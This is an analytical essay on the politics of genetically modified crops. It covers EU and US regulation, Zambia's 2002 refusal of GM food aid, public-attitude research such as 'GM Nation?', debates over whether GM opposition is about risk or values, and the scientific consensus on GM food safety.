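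David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, makes a related objection to cultural explanations in *The Politics of Precaution*. The United States was stricter than Europe about many health and environmental risks from the 1960s to the 1980s, and Europe became the stricter side only around 1990. Deep national attitudes to risk would not reverse within a generation. Unlike the other explanations, Vogel's predicts that the first alarm about genetic engineering would come from the United States, as it did. But American alarm rarely became law. Congress passed none of the bills on gene splicing in the 1970s, Rifkin only delayed a single experiment, and the United States was never stricter than Europe on GM crops.

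### Who had to win a vote

Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, look instead at interest groups and the institutions they had to work through. In Europe, a company needed governments to approve its crop, so campaigners only had to persuade enough governments to refuse, and they could start with the most sympathetic. Once Austria or Greece had taken a hard line, the EU could keep a single market only by offering stricter common rules, so standards tended to rise towards those of the strictest members. In the United States, agencies dealt with new crops under existing laws, and campaigners needed a majority to change those laws.

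Like Austria before it, Vermont was a small, strict state that forced the whole national market to respond. Congress then overrode Vermont with a weaker rule for the whole country. The EU failed for years to make its members lift their bans, so Austria's pressure helped produce a freeze.

The voting rules cannot explain why so many European governments wanted to refuse GM crops. Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, argues that a wider crisis in the EU gave opponents of the crops more authority, because they tied the crops' novelty to demands for openness and public participation. If so, BSE may have mattered more because it made politicians listen to these opponents than because of its effect on shoppers.

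### Potatoes and soya

Schurman and Munro gave another explanation in their later book, *Fighting for the Future of Food*, which Mohorčich summarises. Every company in the food supply chain depends on the companies it sells to, so pressure on a supermarket or restaurant chain passes back to food processors, farmers and seed companies. If they are right, the outcome depends more on the crop than on the country. Campaigners should win where a few large buyers with brands to protect are close to the consumer in that chain, and lose where the crop goes into animal feed or anonymous ingredients.

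The American record fits this explanation. Monsanto sold American farmers an insect-resistant potato in the 1990s, but restaurant and catering chains told growers they were worried about campaigns over GM french fries, and the potato disappeared from the market. American farmers were not growing GM wheat or rice in the late 2010s either, despite successful tests. In Europe, campaigners got GM soya out of biscuits but not out of pig feed. Neither trust nor political culture explains why Americans gave up the potato or why Europeans kept the feed.

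The supply chain does not explain why no large American supermarket did what Iceland had done with processed food. The suppliers existed, since Iceland had found most of its conventional soya in the United States. The most likely reason is timing. By 2000 more than half of American soya was GM, and farmers, grain traders and food manufacturers had all invested in it. European farmers had planted almost none when the campaign reached them, so their supermarkets could give up GM ingredients without quarrelling with local growers.

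## Zambia's refusal of genetically modified food aid in 2002

In August 2002 the Zambian government stopped importing and distributing GM food aid, although nearly three million of its people were short of food. The maize came from the United States, where grain handlers usually mixed GM and conventional crops. Supporters of GM crops have since said that the refusal caused thousands of deaths, and have blamed European campaigners for Zambia's decision.

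### The shortage and the offer

Drought and floods ruined harvests across southern Africa in 2002, leaving about 15 million people in six countries at risk of famine. Zambia's cereal harvest was a third below average, according to *Foreign Assistance* (2003), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. Seed and fertiliser had reached Zambian farmers late, most of the population lived on less than a dollar a day, and more than a fifth of adults had HIV.

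In February and March, officials from the United States and the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) told Zambia that American donations would probably include GM maize. In June the vice-president said Zambia would gladly take the maize that Zimbabwe had refused. Then a public debate began, and on 12 August ministers held a long open meeting in Lusaka, the capital. *The other side of the story from Zambia* (Killeen, 2002) is an account of the meeting by a participant who opposed GM crops and had expected to be in the minority. He reported that almost everyone agreed with him except the American and WFP officials, a South African biosafety expert and two university deans. Four days after the meeting, the government suspended GM imports.

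President Levy Mwanawasa called the food "poison". Seven Zambian scientists went to the United States in September, at American invitation, to study the question, and then visited South Africa and several European countries. The government did not send the two University of Zambia scientists who had argued for GM food at the national debate, and the state broadcaster cancelled their appearance in a televised debate, according to Times Higher Education's *Debate is 'suppressed' as Zambia turns down GM food*.

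The delegation concluded that GM maize was likely to erode local varieties, that its safety as food was not settled, and that planting it might harm exports to Europe. SADOCC's *Zambia* (2002) reported that the agriculture minister confirmed the refusal on 29 October, citing the precautionary principle.

GAO asked seven biotechnology experts to review the delegation's report. Four gave a view on health: two thought the report was fair and accurate, and two did not. On the environment, three thought it was fair and accurate, two disagreed and one was unsure. Seven people are too few to show what scientists in general thought, but some qualified reviewers clearly took the report seriously. According to Sithole, a scientific team from the Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc, reached very different findings from the delegation's.

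### How good the reasons were

The health argument began with a real difference in diet. Zerbe (2004), in *Feeding the famine?*, points out that southern Africans ate maize at every meal, while Americans ate fairly little, and that nobody had tested GM maize on people close to famine. That was a good reason for more research. But three UN agencies said on 23 August that the maize was unlikely to endanger health, and five days later the European Commission said its scientists had found no evidence that the GM maize varieties they had assessed were harmful. The government was weighing an undemonstrated risk against hunger, which was certain and especially dangerous for people with HIV. *No one dying because of GM rejection* (GMWatch, 2002) reports that the WFP was also giving milled GM maize to as many as 130,000 refugees inside Zambia, which is hard to reconcile with calling the maize poison.

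The worry about seed was better founded, because a maize kernel is a seed. Andrew Natsios, the head of the US aid agency USAID, said that starving people eat seeds rather than plant them. Zerbe answers that Mexican farmers had planted GM maize they received as aid, and that it had crossed with local varieties. The experts who advised GAO generally agreed that the genes would spread, but disagreed about whether this justified a ban. Maize originally came from Mexico, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) thought southern Africa had little maize diversity to lose. American officials added that the grain would probably grow badly there. Some spread was therefore likely, but it probably would not have done serious damage.

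Zambia exported baby corn, honey and organic food to Europe. British supermarkets telephoned Agriflora, a Zambian vegetable exporter, to warn that its organic baby corn would be at risk if GM food aid entered the country, according to the University of Pittsburgh's summary of a book by the political scientist Robert Paarlberg. Agriflora and other growers then lobbied the president. The European Commission said that growing GM maize would not affect a country's right to sell other farm products to the EU. But supermarkets could still choose not to buy them, and the big British chains had already dropped GM ingredients, so the exporters had good reason to worry. Their trade mattered far less to most Zambians than the price of maize meal.

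Safety tests could not settle the objection about sovereignty. The WFP had previously sent GM food to several regions without the recipient governments' approval, and an anonymous US official said of Zambia's refusal, "Beggars can't be choosers". Zambia's right to decide for itself does not show that refusing the food was a good decision.

### Milled maize as a compromise

Several of Zambia's neighbours agreed to take the American grain if it was milled first, because maize meal cannot be planted. The table uses GAO's figures. The last column gives the share of its planned cereal aid that the WFP distributed between July and December 2002.

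| Country | Cereal harvest against five-year average | Response to American maize | Planned cereal aid distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | −29% | Asked for milling | Under 40% |
| Malawi | −15% | Required milling | 87% |
| Mozambique | +5% | Required milling | Under 40% |
| Swaziland | −22% | Raised no objection | 76% |
| Zambia | −33% | Refused it, even milled | Under 40% |
| Zimbabwe | −67% | Required milling and special handling | Under 40% |

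Some of these governments enforced their rules more strictly than others, and Zerbe says Lesotho soon accepted unmilled grain. American officials thought Malawi and Swaziland did better partly because they had few or no restrictions. But Mozambique accepted milled maize and still received less than 40% of its planned cereal. Donors had promised too little food, and the region's roads and railways were poor.

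Maize meal cannot grow or pollinate a field of baby corn, so milling solves the seed problem and most of the export problem. It does not change any health risk, because people still eat the same modified maize, and it does not give a government a choice of food. Zambia's stated objection was mainly about health, so refusing milled maize was at least consistent. Zerbe suspects that other motives mattered as much or more. By the time the region had agreed on milling, forecasters expected a Zambian maize surplus the following season, and farmers feared that late food aid would lower their prices.

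The United States refused to limit its aid to milled maize. Its officials said that milling at home would double the cost of the aid and might suggest that whole grain was unsafe. Milling in South Africa added up to $80 a tonne to distribution costs and cut the maize's shelf life from twelve months to three. There were also delays, and at one point more than 80,000 tonnes of American maize meant for Zimbabwe sat in ports waiting for permits. The FAO's director-general added to the confusion by wrongly writing that an international treaty recommended milling genetically modified grain, and had to send a correction.

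### Replacing the rejected maize

By early November, Zambia had turned down 76,000 tonnes of maize, 19,000 of which were already in the country. The GAO calculated that the full amount would have fed 1.5 million people for three months.

European donors provided some of the replacement food. The Netherlands paid for almost 10,000 tonnes of non-GM white maize from South Africa, which the WFP expected to start arriving in mid-November, according to GMWatch's *Stop putting a GM gun to the head of hungry Zambians*. The Zambian government also encouraged millers to import 300,000 tonnes duty-free and planned to buy 155,000 tonnes itself, though it reportedly gave conflicting figures that encouraged speculation. By the end of March 2003, aid and commercial imports together had more than covered the national shortfall.

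Of the Zambian households surveyed between August and December 2002, 78% had cut the number of meals they ate and 58% had gone without food for a whole day. Hungry villagers in Monze, in the south, looted the banned maize from WFP stores, according to GMWatch (2002). Rural markets still had serious shortages in January 2003.

American policy contributed to the delay. Zerbe cites FAO figures showing that Kenya, Tanzania, South Africa and Uganda together held more than 1.6 million tonnes of maize. WFP officials told GAO that food bought in the region with cash took one to three months to reach people, while food shipped by donors took three to five. But the United States mostly gave its own crops. Natsios said, however, that he had offered Zambia wheat and sorghum, which were not genetically modified, and that the Zambians wanted maize.

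### The dispute over deaths

The highest specific figure for deaths comes from Roger Bate of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He wrote in *National Review* in August 2004 that "perhaps as many as 20,000" Zambians had died because of Mwanawasa's policies, but gave no source or calculation. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reproduces the article in its *Focus on Africa* and reasonably asks for his evidence. Natsios had also accused campaign groups of putting millions of lives at risk, but this was a warning about the whole region, not a count of deaths.

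The claim that the refusal killed nobody is also unproven. Obed Lungu, dean of agriculture at the University of Zambia, said in November 2002 that nobody was starving. James Morris, the head of the WFP, expected to avoid "a serious loss of life" but did not rule out some deaths. Dawn found no confirmed deaths from starvation in a hard-hit part of southern Zambia, but reported that villagers were becoming anaemic and people with AIDS were getting worse, while several thousand tonnes of relief maize sat in a warehouse in the nearest town.

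The nutrition surveys are evidence against a death toll in the tens of thousands, but they are not conclusive. In selected districts of Malawi, Mozambique, Swaziland and Zambia, acute malnutrition among children under five was generally between 2% and 8% around the turn of the year, below the 10% to 15% typical of a severe food crisis. The surveys left out adults and did not rule out pockets of deaths from hunger. GAO concluded that the region had avoided famine, and did not attribute any deaths to Zambia's decision. To attribute deaths to it, researchers would need to compare death rates in places that lost food deliveries with rates in similar places that did not. Bate's figure is a guess, although the lost deliveries may well have shortened some lives, given how many Zambians had HIV.

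### Whether the opposition came from Europe

Paarlberg (2023), in *Sustainable Food and Farming*, argues that well-fed people in rich countries turned against GM crops because they gained little from them, and spread their opposition to countries that had more to gain. In Europe the Zambian delegation met Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Soil Association. Greenpeace warned that organic sales to Europe would collapse if Zambia accepted GM crops. Another British group said, without basis, that GM maize might introduce a virus similar to HIV, a frightening claim in a country in the middle of an AIDS epidemic. The Swedish and Norwegian embassies and the Danish aid agency funded a Zambian organisation whose leader spoke against the maize at a public meeting. European donors also paid for training that, in Paarlberg's view, taught African regulators how to keep GM crops out.

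This is good evidence that European campaigners tried to influence Zambia, and that some of them behaved irresponsibly. It is weaker evidence that they caused the refusal, because the government suspended GM imports in August and the scientists did not travel until September. European funding for a local group also does not show that the funders chose its opinions. Three Zambian scientific institutions separately advised against the maize, according to an account in GMWatch's *The real story behind the food crisis in Zambia* (2003).

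Zerbe objects that explanations like Paarlberg's treat African governments as pawns. He argues that they were protecting farmers who could not compete with subsidised Western crops but could earn more by selling non-GM and organic food. Zambia and its neighbours faced much the same campaigns and the same European market but reached different decisions, which supports his view. But his argument also partly supports Paarlberg's. Non-GM maize was worth protecting largely because European shoppers and supermarkets had rejected GM food, so the European campaign affected Zambia even if campaigners persuaded no ministers.

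Zerbe also thinks the United States used the famine to spread GM crops in Africa and isolate Europe. Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, did cite the African refusals in support of the complaint against the EU at the World Trade Organization in 2003. But the United States seems to have sent GM maize more out of habit than as part of a plan. It had been sending its own crops as aid for nearly fifty years, and a senior USAID official admitted that the agency had not expected GM maize to become such an obstacle.

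### Zambian and Kenyan policy since 2002

Zambia kept its ban after the emergency. In June 2004 the deputy agriculture minister said the country was not ready for GM food without proper research, according to *Zambia refuses GM foods* (GMWatch, 2004). Zambia has since become one of the largest producers of white maize, the kind most Africans eat. *Kenya should remove restrictions on GMO maize imports from SA* (Sihlobo, 2026) lists non-GM maize among Zambia's exports.

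Kenya has changed its policy on GM crops more than once. It approved insect-resistant cotton in 2019, and in October 2022, during a drought, President William Ruto's government lifted a ten-year ban on GM crops and imports. The Kenya Peasants League and other groups challenged this in court, arguing that the government had not consulted the public or assessed the risks properly. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal blocked imports of GM food (Leny, 2026, *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs*). Critics in Kenya also argue that the country's maize yields are low because of poor soils and too little fertiliser, which GM seed would not fix.

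In July 2026 Kenya's biosafety authority told border officials to release GM imports only after it had cleared them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). By September, after another drought, the country needed to import about two million tonnes of maize, half of what it needs each year. South Africa had a record harvest and more than three million tonnes to export, but much of its maize is genetically modified. In allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026), Sihlobo, a South African agricultural economist whose country would gain from selling maize to Kenya, urged Kenya to lift its restrictions.

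## What people objected to: risk, values and psychology

Zambia's president called American maize poison, while the country's exporters worried about losing European customers. European arguments about GM food also mixed health warnings with other grievances. According to the proxy thesis, the health warnings largely stood in for objections based on values, such as dislike of corporate control and of interference with nature. Those objections do not depend on physical harm, so if the thesis is right, no safety test could have ended the dispute.

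It is hard to deny that people objected to more than the risk of harm. In a talk titled *Perceptions and Public Policy*, the British risk researcher Pidgeon (2004) said that such disputes were no longer only about harm, "if they ever were", but also about history, trust and how institutions had performed. The stronger claim, that people who talked about health mostly meant something else, needs evidence about what they were thinking.

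### What people said in focus groups

The European Commission funded the most thorough attempt to find out what people objected to, *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001). Between autumn 1998 and autumn 1999, the researchers recruited 55 groups, totalling 432 people, in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The groups held 70 two-hour sessions. Except in Germany, recruiters said only that the discussion would be about changes in food, so that people would not prepare or stay away. They tried to exclude farmers, biologists and people who worked in the media. The researcher leading the discussion did not mention GM crops for the first half-hour.

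Participants talked mostly about uncertainty. They assumed that regulators could deal with known, short-term dangers, but thought nobody could know the long-term effects. They accepted this as unavoidable and did not ask for zero risk. They were annoyed when officials said there was "no scientific evidence" of harm, because that is not the same as evidence of no harm. Because they expected surprises, they kept asking what the crops were for and whether anyone needed them.

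Participants came to ask "Why do we need this?", which sounds like a value objection, by thinking about risk. They reasoned that a technology that may have unpleasant surprises should be used only for a good reason. Marris and colleagues therefore reject the simple proxy thesis. One of the ten "myths" they list, which officials, companies and campaigners believed about the public, is that opposition comes from "other" factors, ethical or political, that have nothing to do with risk. Officials' favourite example was the crossing of species barriers. Participants did raise it, but it was not a major theme even among practising Catholics, and they linked it to the difficulty of predicting how a new organism would behave.

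In a 2002 summary of the study, Marris and colleagues say that participants knew little about genetics, but that most of their concerns did not rest on mistakes about it. The idea that people objected because they did not understand the science is therefore another of the myths. Participants relied on everyday knowledge, for example that bees fly from field to field and that people break rules, and most of all on what they knew of how institutions had behaved in the past. They saw BSE as typical of official behaviour.

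Focus groups can show which arguments people use, but not how many people hold them. The German groups all came from one state and the Spanish ones from Catalonia. The researchers also started with a list of likely influences, drawn largely from an earlier British study, that included past experience of untrustworthy institutions. They found much the same arguments in every country and few differences between groups, even though one group in each country was made up of people with a high level of scientific education. The arguments may really have been widespread, but the similarity could also be because every group followed the same discussion guide and the same team interpreted the results.

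### "GM Nation?"

In summer 2003 the British government held a six-week public debate, "GM Nation?", before deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. According to *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), small workshops with ordinary citizens first helped to choose the questions. About 20,000 people then attended more than 600 open meetings, and more than 36,500 filled in a questionnaire on paper or online.

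The answers were overwhelmingly hostile. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reproduces part of the official report, in which 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and only 8% were happy to eat GM food. Health was at least as common a worry as the others. Some 93% agreed that too little was known about long-term health effects, and the same share agreed that profit drove the technology more than the public interest did, while 84% called the technology an unacceptable interference with nature.

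But the participants were volunteers, and people who spend an evening discussing GM crops are likely to have strong views. The evaluators therefore commissioned a survey that put the debate's questions to 1,363 people chosen to represent the British public. The table compares the two sets of answers, using survey figures from Ipsos' *GM Food*.

| Statement | Agreed in the debate | Agreed in the survey |
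|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| They could benefit consumers, for example through cheaper food | 14% | 45% |
| They could benefit the environment, for example through less pesticide | 14% | 44% |

Self-selection therefore made little difference to the figure on health but a very large difference to the figures on benefits. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) conclude in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* that there was no single "public opinion" and that there was a good deal of ambivalence alongside outright opposition.

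The organisers had expected the problem and looked for signs of an organised campaign in 200 of the written answers. They found only three people who had copied out the same list of questions. They also found that people who had received the form from somebody else answered much like the rest. Neither check rules out self-selection, since friends often share opinions. South-west England supplied 22% of the forms but had only 8% of the population.

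The organisers also recruited 77 ordinary people into ten "narrow-but-deep" groups, which met twice, two weeks apart, and researched the subject in between. According to Open University's *The GM Nation? debate*, these people were less certain than those at the open meetings and wanted to delay GM crops, not abandon them. After the two weeks they were more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reported as a general rule that the more people chose to find out, the more strongly they objected. The groups are weak evidence for such a rule, because the 77 people picked their own reading a few years after the intense press coverage of 1999, and the organisers had no similar group who read nothing.

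The debate had little effect on policy. Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign that the government used the results in its later decisions. The government had also separated the public debate from its reviews of the science and the economics, which made it easy not to treat the public's views as evidence.

### Why objections took the form of risks

EU law and world trade rules both required evidence of risk, so governments with other aims had a strong reason to present those aims as safety concerns. Even the Greenpeace activists on trial in Norwich had to base their defence on stray pollen, whatever their other objections to GM maize.

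Public meetings worked in much the same way. Marris and colleagues attended events run by scientists, officials and companies, and saw the organisers cut off almost everyone who raised a political question, telling them "this is not the right place". Anybody who wanted an answer had to ask about safety. This also benefited the companies, because they could hope to win a dispute about safety with test results.

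Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argues in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that research may deepen a dispute instead of settling it. Nature is complicated, and different sciences study different parts of it, so more research can give each side more respectable evidence that suits its values. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". One of his examples is the discovery of modified genes in Mexican maize. Plant geneticists tended to see a familiar exchange of genes, while ecologists saw a disturbance with unpredictable effects. Sarewitz thinks people should argue openly about what they want before asking scientists how to achieve it.

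Britain's farm-scale evaluations fit this account quite well, because data on weeds and insects could not show how much farmland wildlife was worth compared with easier weed control. But some disputes are about facts. If Pusztai had shown that a common piece of inserted DNA damaged rats' guts, many supporters of GM food would have changed their minds, whatever they thought of organic farming.

### Epistemic risk and the anti-science label

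In 2000 Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder who won a Nobel Peace Prize for raising harvests in poor countries, warned of "antiscience zealotry" among opponents of biotechnology. Many scientists have made similar criticisms. In *Genetically Modified Plants* (2013), for example, Verma describes most public concerns as hypothetical and without scientific basis.

The philosopher Justin Biddle took the title of his reply, *Antiscience Zealotry* (2018), from Borlaug's phrase. Biddle argues that the dispute is better understood as a difference in values than as a result of ignorance, bias or dishonesty on either side. He starts from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Data never prove a claim completely, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each mistake would be.

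Suppose two people read the same studies of a new crop and agree that there is a 1% chance of a serious harm that the tests missed. Call the chance of harm *p*, the loss if the crop is harmful *H* and the gain if it is harmless *B*. If both go by expected value, approving the crop makes sense when

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

- **The first person** thinks the harm would be 20 times as bad as the benefit would be good. The limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Since 1% is below that, this person approves the crop.
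- **The second person** thinks the harm would be irreversible and 500 times as bad. The limit is 1/501, or about 0.2%. Since 1% is above that, this person wants more tests.

They agree about the biology but disagree about what to do. It would be a mistake to call the second person anti-science, because facts about the crop don't determine how bad an irreversible harm would be. Better evidence could still lead them to agree, since both would approve the crop if new trials lowered the estimated chance of harm to 0.1%.

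Epistemic risk is a broader idea that covers the risk of error at every stage of research, including the choice of question, method and comparison. In the argument over lacewings, for example, comparing Bt maize with sprayed maize could hide a harm, while comparing it with unsprayed maize could hide a benefit. The comparison researchers choose makes one of these mistakes more likely.

The anti-science label has other problems. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Debate over GMOs and other science controversies should center more in values* (2015), published on a pro-biotechnology site, observes that people who opposed science would not put so much effort into recruiting scientists and citing studies. Many campaigners do both, though citing only favourable studies is also a way of ignoring evidence. *Why Science Can’t Break the GMO Stalemate* (Doezema, 2019), a review of a book by the former anti-GM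 campaigner Mark Lynas, criticises the book for claiming to offer a clear-eyed scientific view while repeating two decades of familiar arguments.

Biddle's account fits people who want more proof or who object to patents or monopolies, but it does not justify false statements. The British group that told Zambians GM maize might introduce a virus like HIV had no evidence for the claim, so it was not applying a stricter standard of proof. The label is therefore fair for particular claims that people keep making against good evidence, but not for opposition to GM crops as a whole.

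### Absolute opposition and disgust

The best-known evidence for the proxy thesis is an American survey. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed 859 people who matched the population in age, gender and income, and found that 64% opposed genetic modification. They classed opponents as absolute if they also agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. 71% of opponents, or 45% of all respondents, were absolute.

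The absolute opponents were more easily disgusted in general, and the idea of somebody eating GM food disgusted them more than it did other people. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers controlled for people's own estimates of risks and benefits. Better safety data will not persuade people who would ban a food whatever the risk, because risk is not their main reason for opposing it.

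Edward Royzman, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues disputed both parts of this. In *What Lies Beneath?* (2017) they argued that the survey had not measured disgust properly. Disgust in the strict sense involves nausea and loss of appetite, and when they measured that, it did not predict opposition to GM food. Inbar and Scott defended the link in a 2018 reply. In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020), Royzman and colleagues argued for the simpler view that people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value.

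The survey question is weak because it asks people to suppose that the benefits are great and the risks minor. Someone who thinks GM food is dangerous may not believe this and may just be repeating their opposition. It is also unclear whether disgust causes the opposition, because people often find food disgusting once they think it is unsafe.

People's behaviour suggests that few are strictly absolute in their opposition. In Vermont, opposition to GM food fell after labels appeared, even though the labels did not change how the food was made. In "GM Nation?", 54% of those whose written answers the organisers analysed said they never wanted GM crops grown, while 49% named a condition that would have to be met first. Those figures add up to 103%, so at least a few people gave both answers.

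Most opposition also isn't absolute, because people's views depend heavily on benefits. *A review of research on public attitudes to Genetically Modified foods*, by Rowe and Watermeyer, concludes that perceived benefits are probably critical to acceptance, more so than perceived risks. The 1999 Eurobarometer gives some support to each side. *Biotechnology and the European public*, by Sakellaris, Torgersen and colleagues, reports that people were unwilling to accept risks from biotechnology where they saw real moral difficulties, no real benefits, or both.

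### What opponents know

*Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most*, a 2019 paper by Fernbach, Light and colleagues, became popular with critics of the campaigns. The researchers asked a representative sample of about 500 American adults how well they understood GM food, then gave them true-or-false questions on general science and genetics. Stronger opponents tended to score lower but rate their own understanding higher. A parallel study in the United States, France and Germany gave similar results, bringing the total to more than 2,000 people. The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

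Some of the same researchers later found this pattern across seven subjects, including GM food, and again in attitudes to Covid vaccines (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022, *Knowledge Overconfidence Is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues*). But an independent team, Lackner and colleagues (2023), used large European and American surveys to study attitudes to science in general, and found that overconfidence and negative attitudes were most common among people with a middling amount of knowledge, not the least.

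Even if the GM result is right, it is a correlation, so it does not show that ignorance caused the opposition. The test covered science, but people who say they understand GM food may be thinking of Monsanto, patents or BSE, the kind of knowledge that participants in the European focus groups relied on. Rowe and Watermeyer also warn that many studies use a handful of true-or-false questions on which the average person does only slightly better than chance. They tentatively conclude that people who know more about the subject tend to be more positive, while people who have merely heard more about it tend to be more negative.

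Teaching experiments can test cause and effect more directly than surveys can. In *Modifying Attitudes about Modified Foods* (2019), McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues first surveyed people in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands and found that those who knew more about GM technology liked it better. They then ran a five-week study with 231 American undergraduates, in which learning the science behind GM food improved students' attitudes, made them more willing to eat it and reduced how risky they thought it was.

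That seems to contradict "GM Nation?", where two weeks of study made people more worried. But the students learned how genetic modification works from material the researchers chose, while the British participants read whatever they could find, including newspapers and campaign websites. The students were also young and American, and probably had weaker opinions to begin with. Learning how a gene gets into a plant may well calm fears about the process, but it doesn't address concerns about who owns the seed. The result does count against the strong proxy thesis, because lessons in biology should not have made much difference if fear of harm had only been a cover for other objections.

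### Essence and purpose

Blancke, Van Breusegem and colleagues (2015), in *Fatal Attraction*, argue that anti-GM messages are easy to believe because they fit intuitions that nearly everyone has. People tend to think that each living thing has an essence, a hidden core that makes it what it is, and they may think of DNA as that essence. Moving a gene from a fish to a tomato then seems to give the tomato some of the fish's essence. The article cites an American poll in which fewer than half of respondents rejected the idea that such a tomato would taste of fish.

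People also tend to see purpose in nature, so changing an organism looks like interfering with a plan. Disgust, which evolved to protect us from contaminated food, strengthens this reaction. On this account, a picture of a tomato with a fish's tail was enough to turn people against genetically modified crops, because they were already inclined to react this way.

The argument is plausible, but the article is a review and reports no new experiment. One of its authors, Marc Van Montagu, helped invent the use of *Agrobacterium* to modify plants and founded a company to sell the results, though that does not make the argument wrong. A bigger problem is that these intuitions should be much the same everywhere and at all times, so they cannot explain why the British bought GM tomato paste in 1996 and rejected GM soya in 1999, or why few people object to insulin from bacteria that carry a human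 gene.

The theory also predicts that people will object much less to moving a gene within a species than between species. Rowe and Watermeyer report that people do prefer transfers within a species, but that the difference is generally very small. The modification's purpose matters far more. In the focus groups, people called GM crops unnatural but said the same about pesticides and some conventional breeding. Intuitions about essence probably made the fish tomato memorable and helped spread the word "Frankenfood", but they do not seem to have determined who opposed the technology.

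### How far the proxy thesis holds

The thesis fits governments best. Most EU members opted out of growing GM crops once they could do so without claiming a new danger, which suggests that risk was not the real reason for many earlier bans. The thesis also fits some organisers, such as the French activists who openly called their fight political.

The evidence about the wider public points the other way. In the 2003 survey, 85% said that too little was known about long-term health effects, but only 36% opposed GM food. At least 49% therefore had doubts about health that could not have been disguised opposition, because they did not oppose GM food. Saying that too little is known is a mild statement, but 54% also agreed that GM food posed risks to future generations. Respondents were more uneasy than terrified, since only 31% said the idea filled them with dread and 40% said it did not.

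The thesis is also somewhat condescending, because it implies that a parent who worries about allergies is really worried about capitalism or the sanctity of nature. The worry about allergies was not foolish, since American regulators had the same worry about StarLink maize. Marris and colleagues argue that officials used talk of "ethical" concerns in much the same way as talk of ignorance, and that both let them avoid people's questions about how regulators handled uncertainty.

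For many people, objections about risk and objections about values were hard to separate. Somebody who thinks a company puts profit first has a reason to doubt its safety data, so distrust of Monsanto could be both. Ethical, cultural and other influences on acceptance also affect which evidence people trust, so Solti and Fébel (2026), in *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, go too far in saying that these influences are largely independent of the scientific evidence. Better tests by scientists the public trusted could have answered some doubts about health, but not the objections to patents or large-scale farming.

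## The Séralini study and the scientific consensus on safety

When European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1999, scientists had published very little about the effects of eating them, as Pusztai had pointed out. Most of the research behind today's scientific consensus came later. The consensus is that approved GM foods are no riskier to eat than their conventional counterparts, a narrower claim than people on both sides often suggest.

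### What the main assessments examined

The EU funded much of this research. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) summarised 50 projects, which involved more than 400 research groups and about €200 million in grants. Drawing on these and the 81 projects covered in an earlier volume, it concluded that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than the products of conventional plant breeding.

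The editors used "per se" to mean that the technique adds no special danger, not that every GM plant is safe. The number of projects also overstates how much of the work was about food. Only ten of the 50 came under food safety, and some of those developed ways to detect GM ingredients. Projects in other areas dealt with soil, insects, biofuels or public communication. The Commission was not a neutral publisher, since its foreword promoted biotechnology as part of a plan for Europe's economy.

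The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) is more thorough. Its committee of 20 people from different disciplines heard 80 speakers, read more than 700 documents and comments from the public, and examined more than 900 publications. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale carried different health risks from conventionally bred ones, but acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

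The National Academies committee could also compare populations, because Americans and Canadians had been eating GM food since the 1990s while people in Britain and western Europe had largely refused it. The committee found no pattern of differences in cancer, obesity, kidney disease or several other conditions that matched the consumption of GM food. Such a comparison should reveal a large effect but could easily miss a small one, because the two populations differ in many other ways.

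Solti and Fébel report that 95% of farm animals, apparently in the United States, eat GM feed with no effect on their health. But farmers slaughter most of these animals young, so a disease that takes years to develop would not appear in them.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published the best-known survey of scientists' opinions in 2015. In it, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered GM food generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. The members worked in every field, so the survey is good evidence that the consensus exists but weaker evidence that it is right, since an astronomer probably relies on the National Academies much as anyone else would. Caradus cites an Italian survey in which 81% of members of agricultural science societies thought GM food was safe, compared with 54% of the public. Those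 scientists know more about crops, though some may also have a professional interest in the technology.

### What the consensus leaves out

The National Academies committee deliberately avoided any general verdict on GM crops. Nearly all its evidence concerned herbicide tolerance and insect resistance in maize, soya and cotton. A crop with altered nutrients might have different effects. The committee therefore recommended safety tests for any new variety with novel and potentially hazardous characteristics, whether or not breeders had used genetic engineering.

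Its findings on farming were mixed:

- **Weeds.** In many places weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate. Farmers used less herbicide per hectare when they first adopted the crops, but the reduction generally did not last.
- **Insects.** Farmers sprayed less insecticide on Bt maize and cotton. Insects were slow to evolve resistance where American farmers had to plant some non-Bt crops nearby, but in India resistant pink bollworm, a cotton pest, had become widespread.
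- **Yields.** Bt crops reduced losses where pests were severe and farmers had no practical chemical alternative. But American yields of maize, soya and cotton rose no faster after farmers switched to GM varieties than before.
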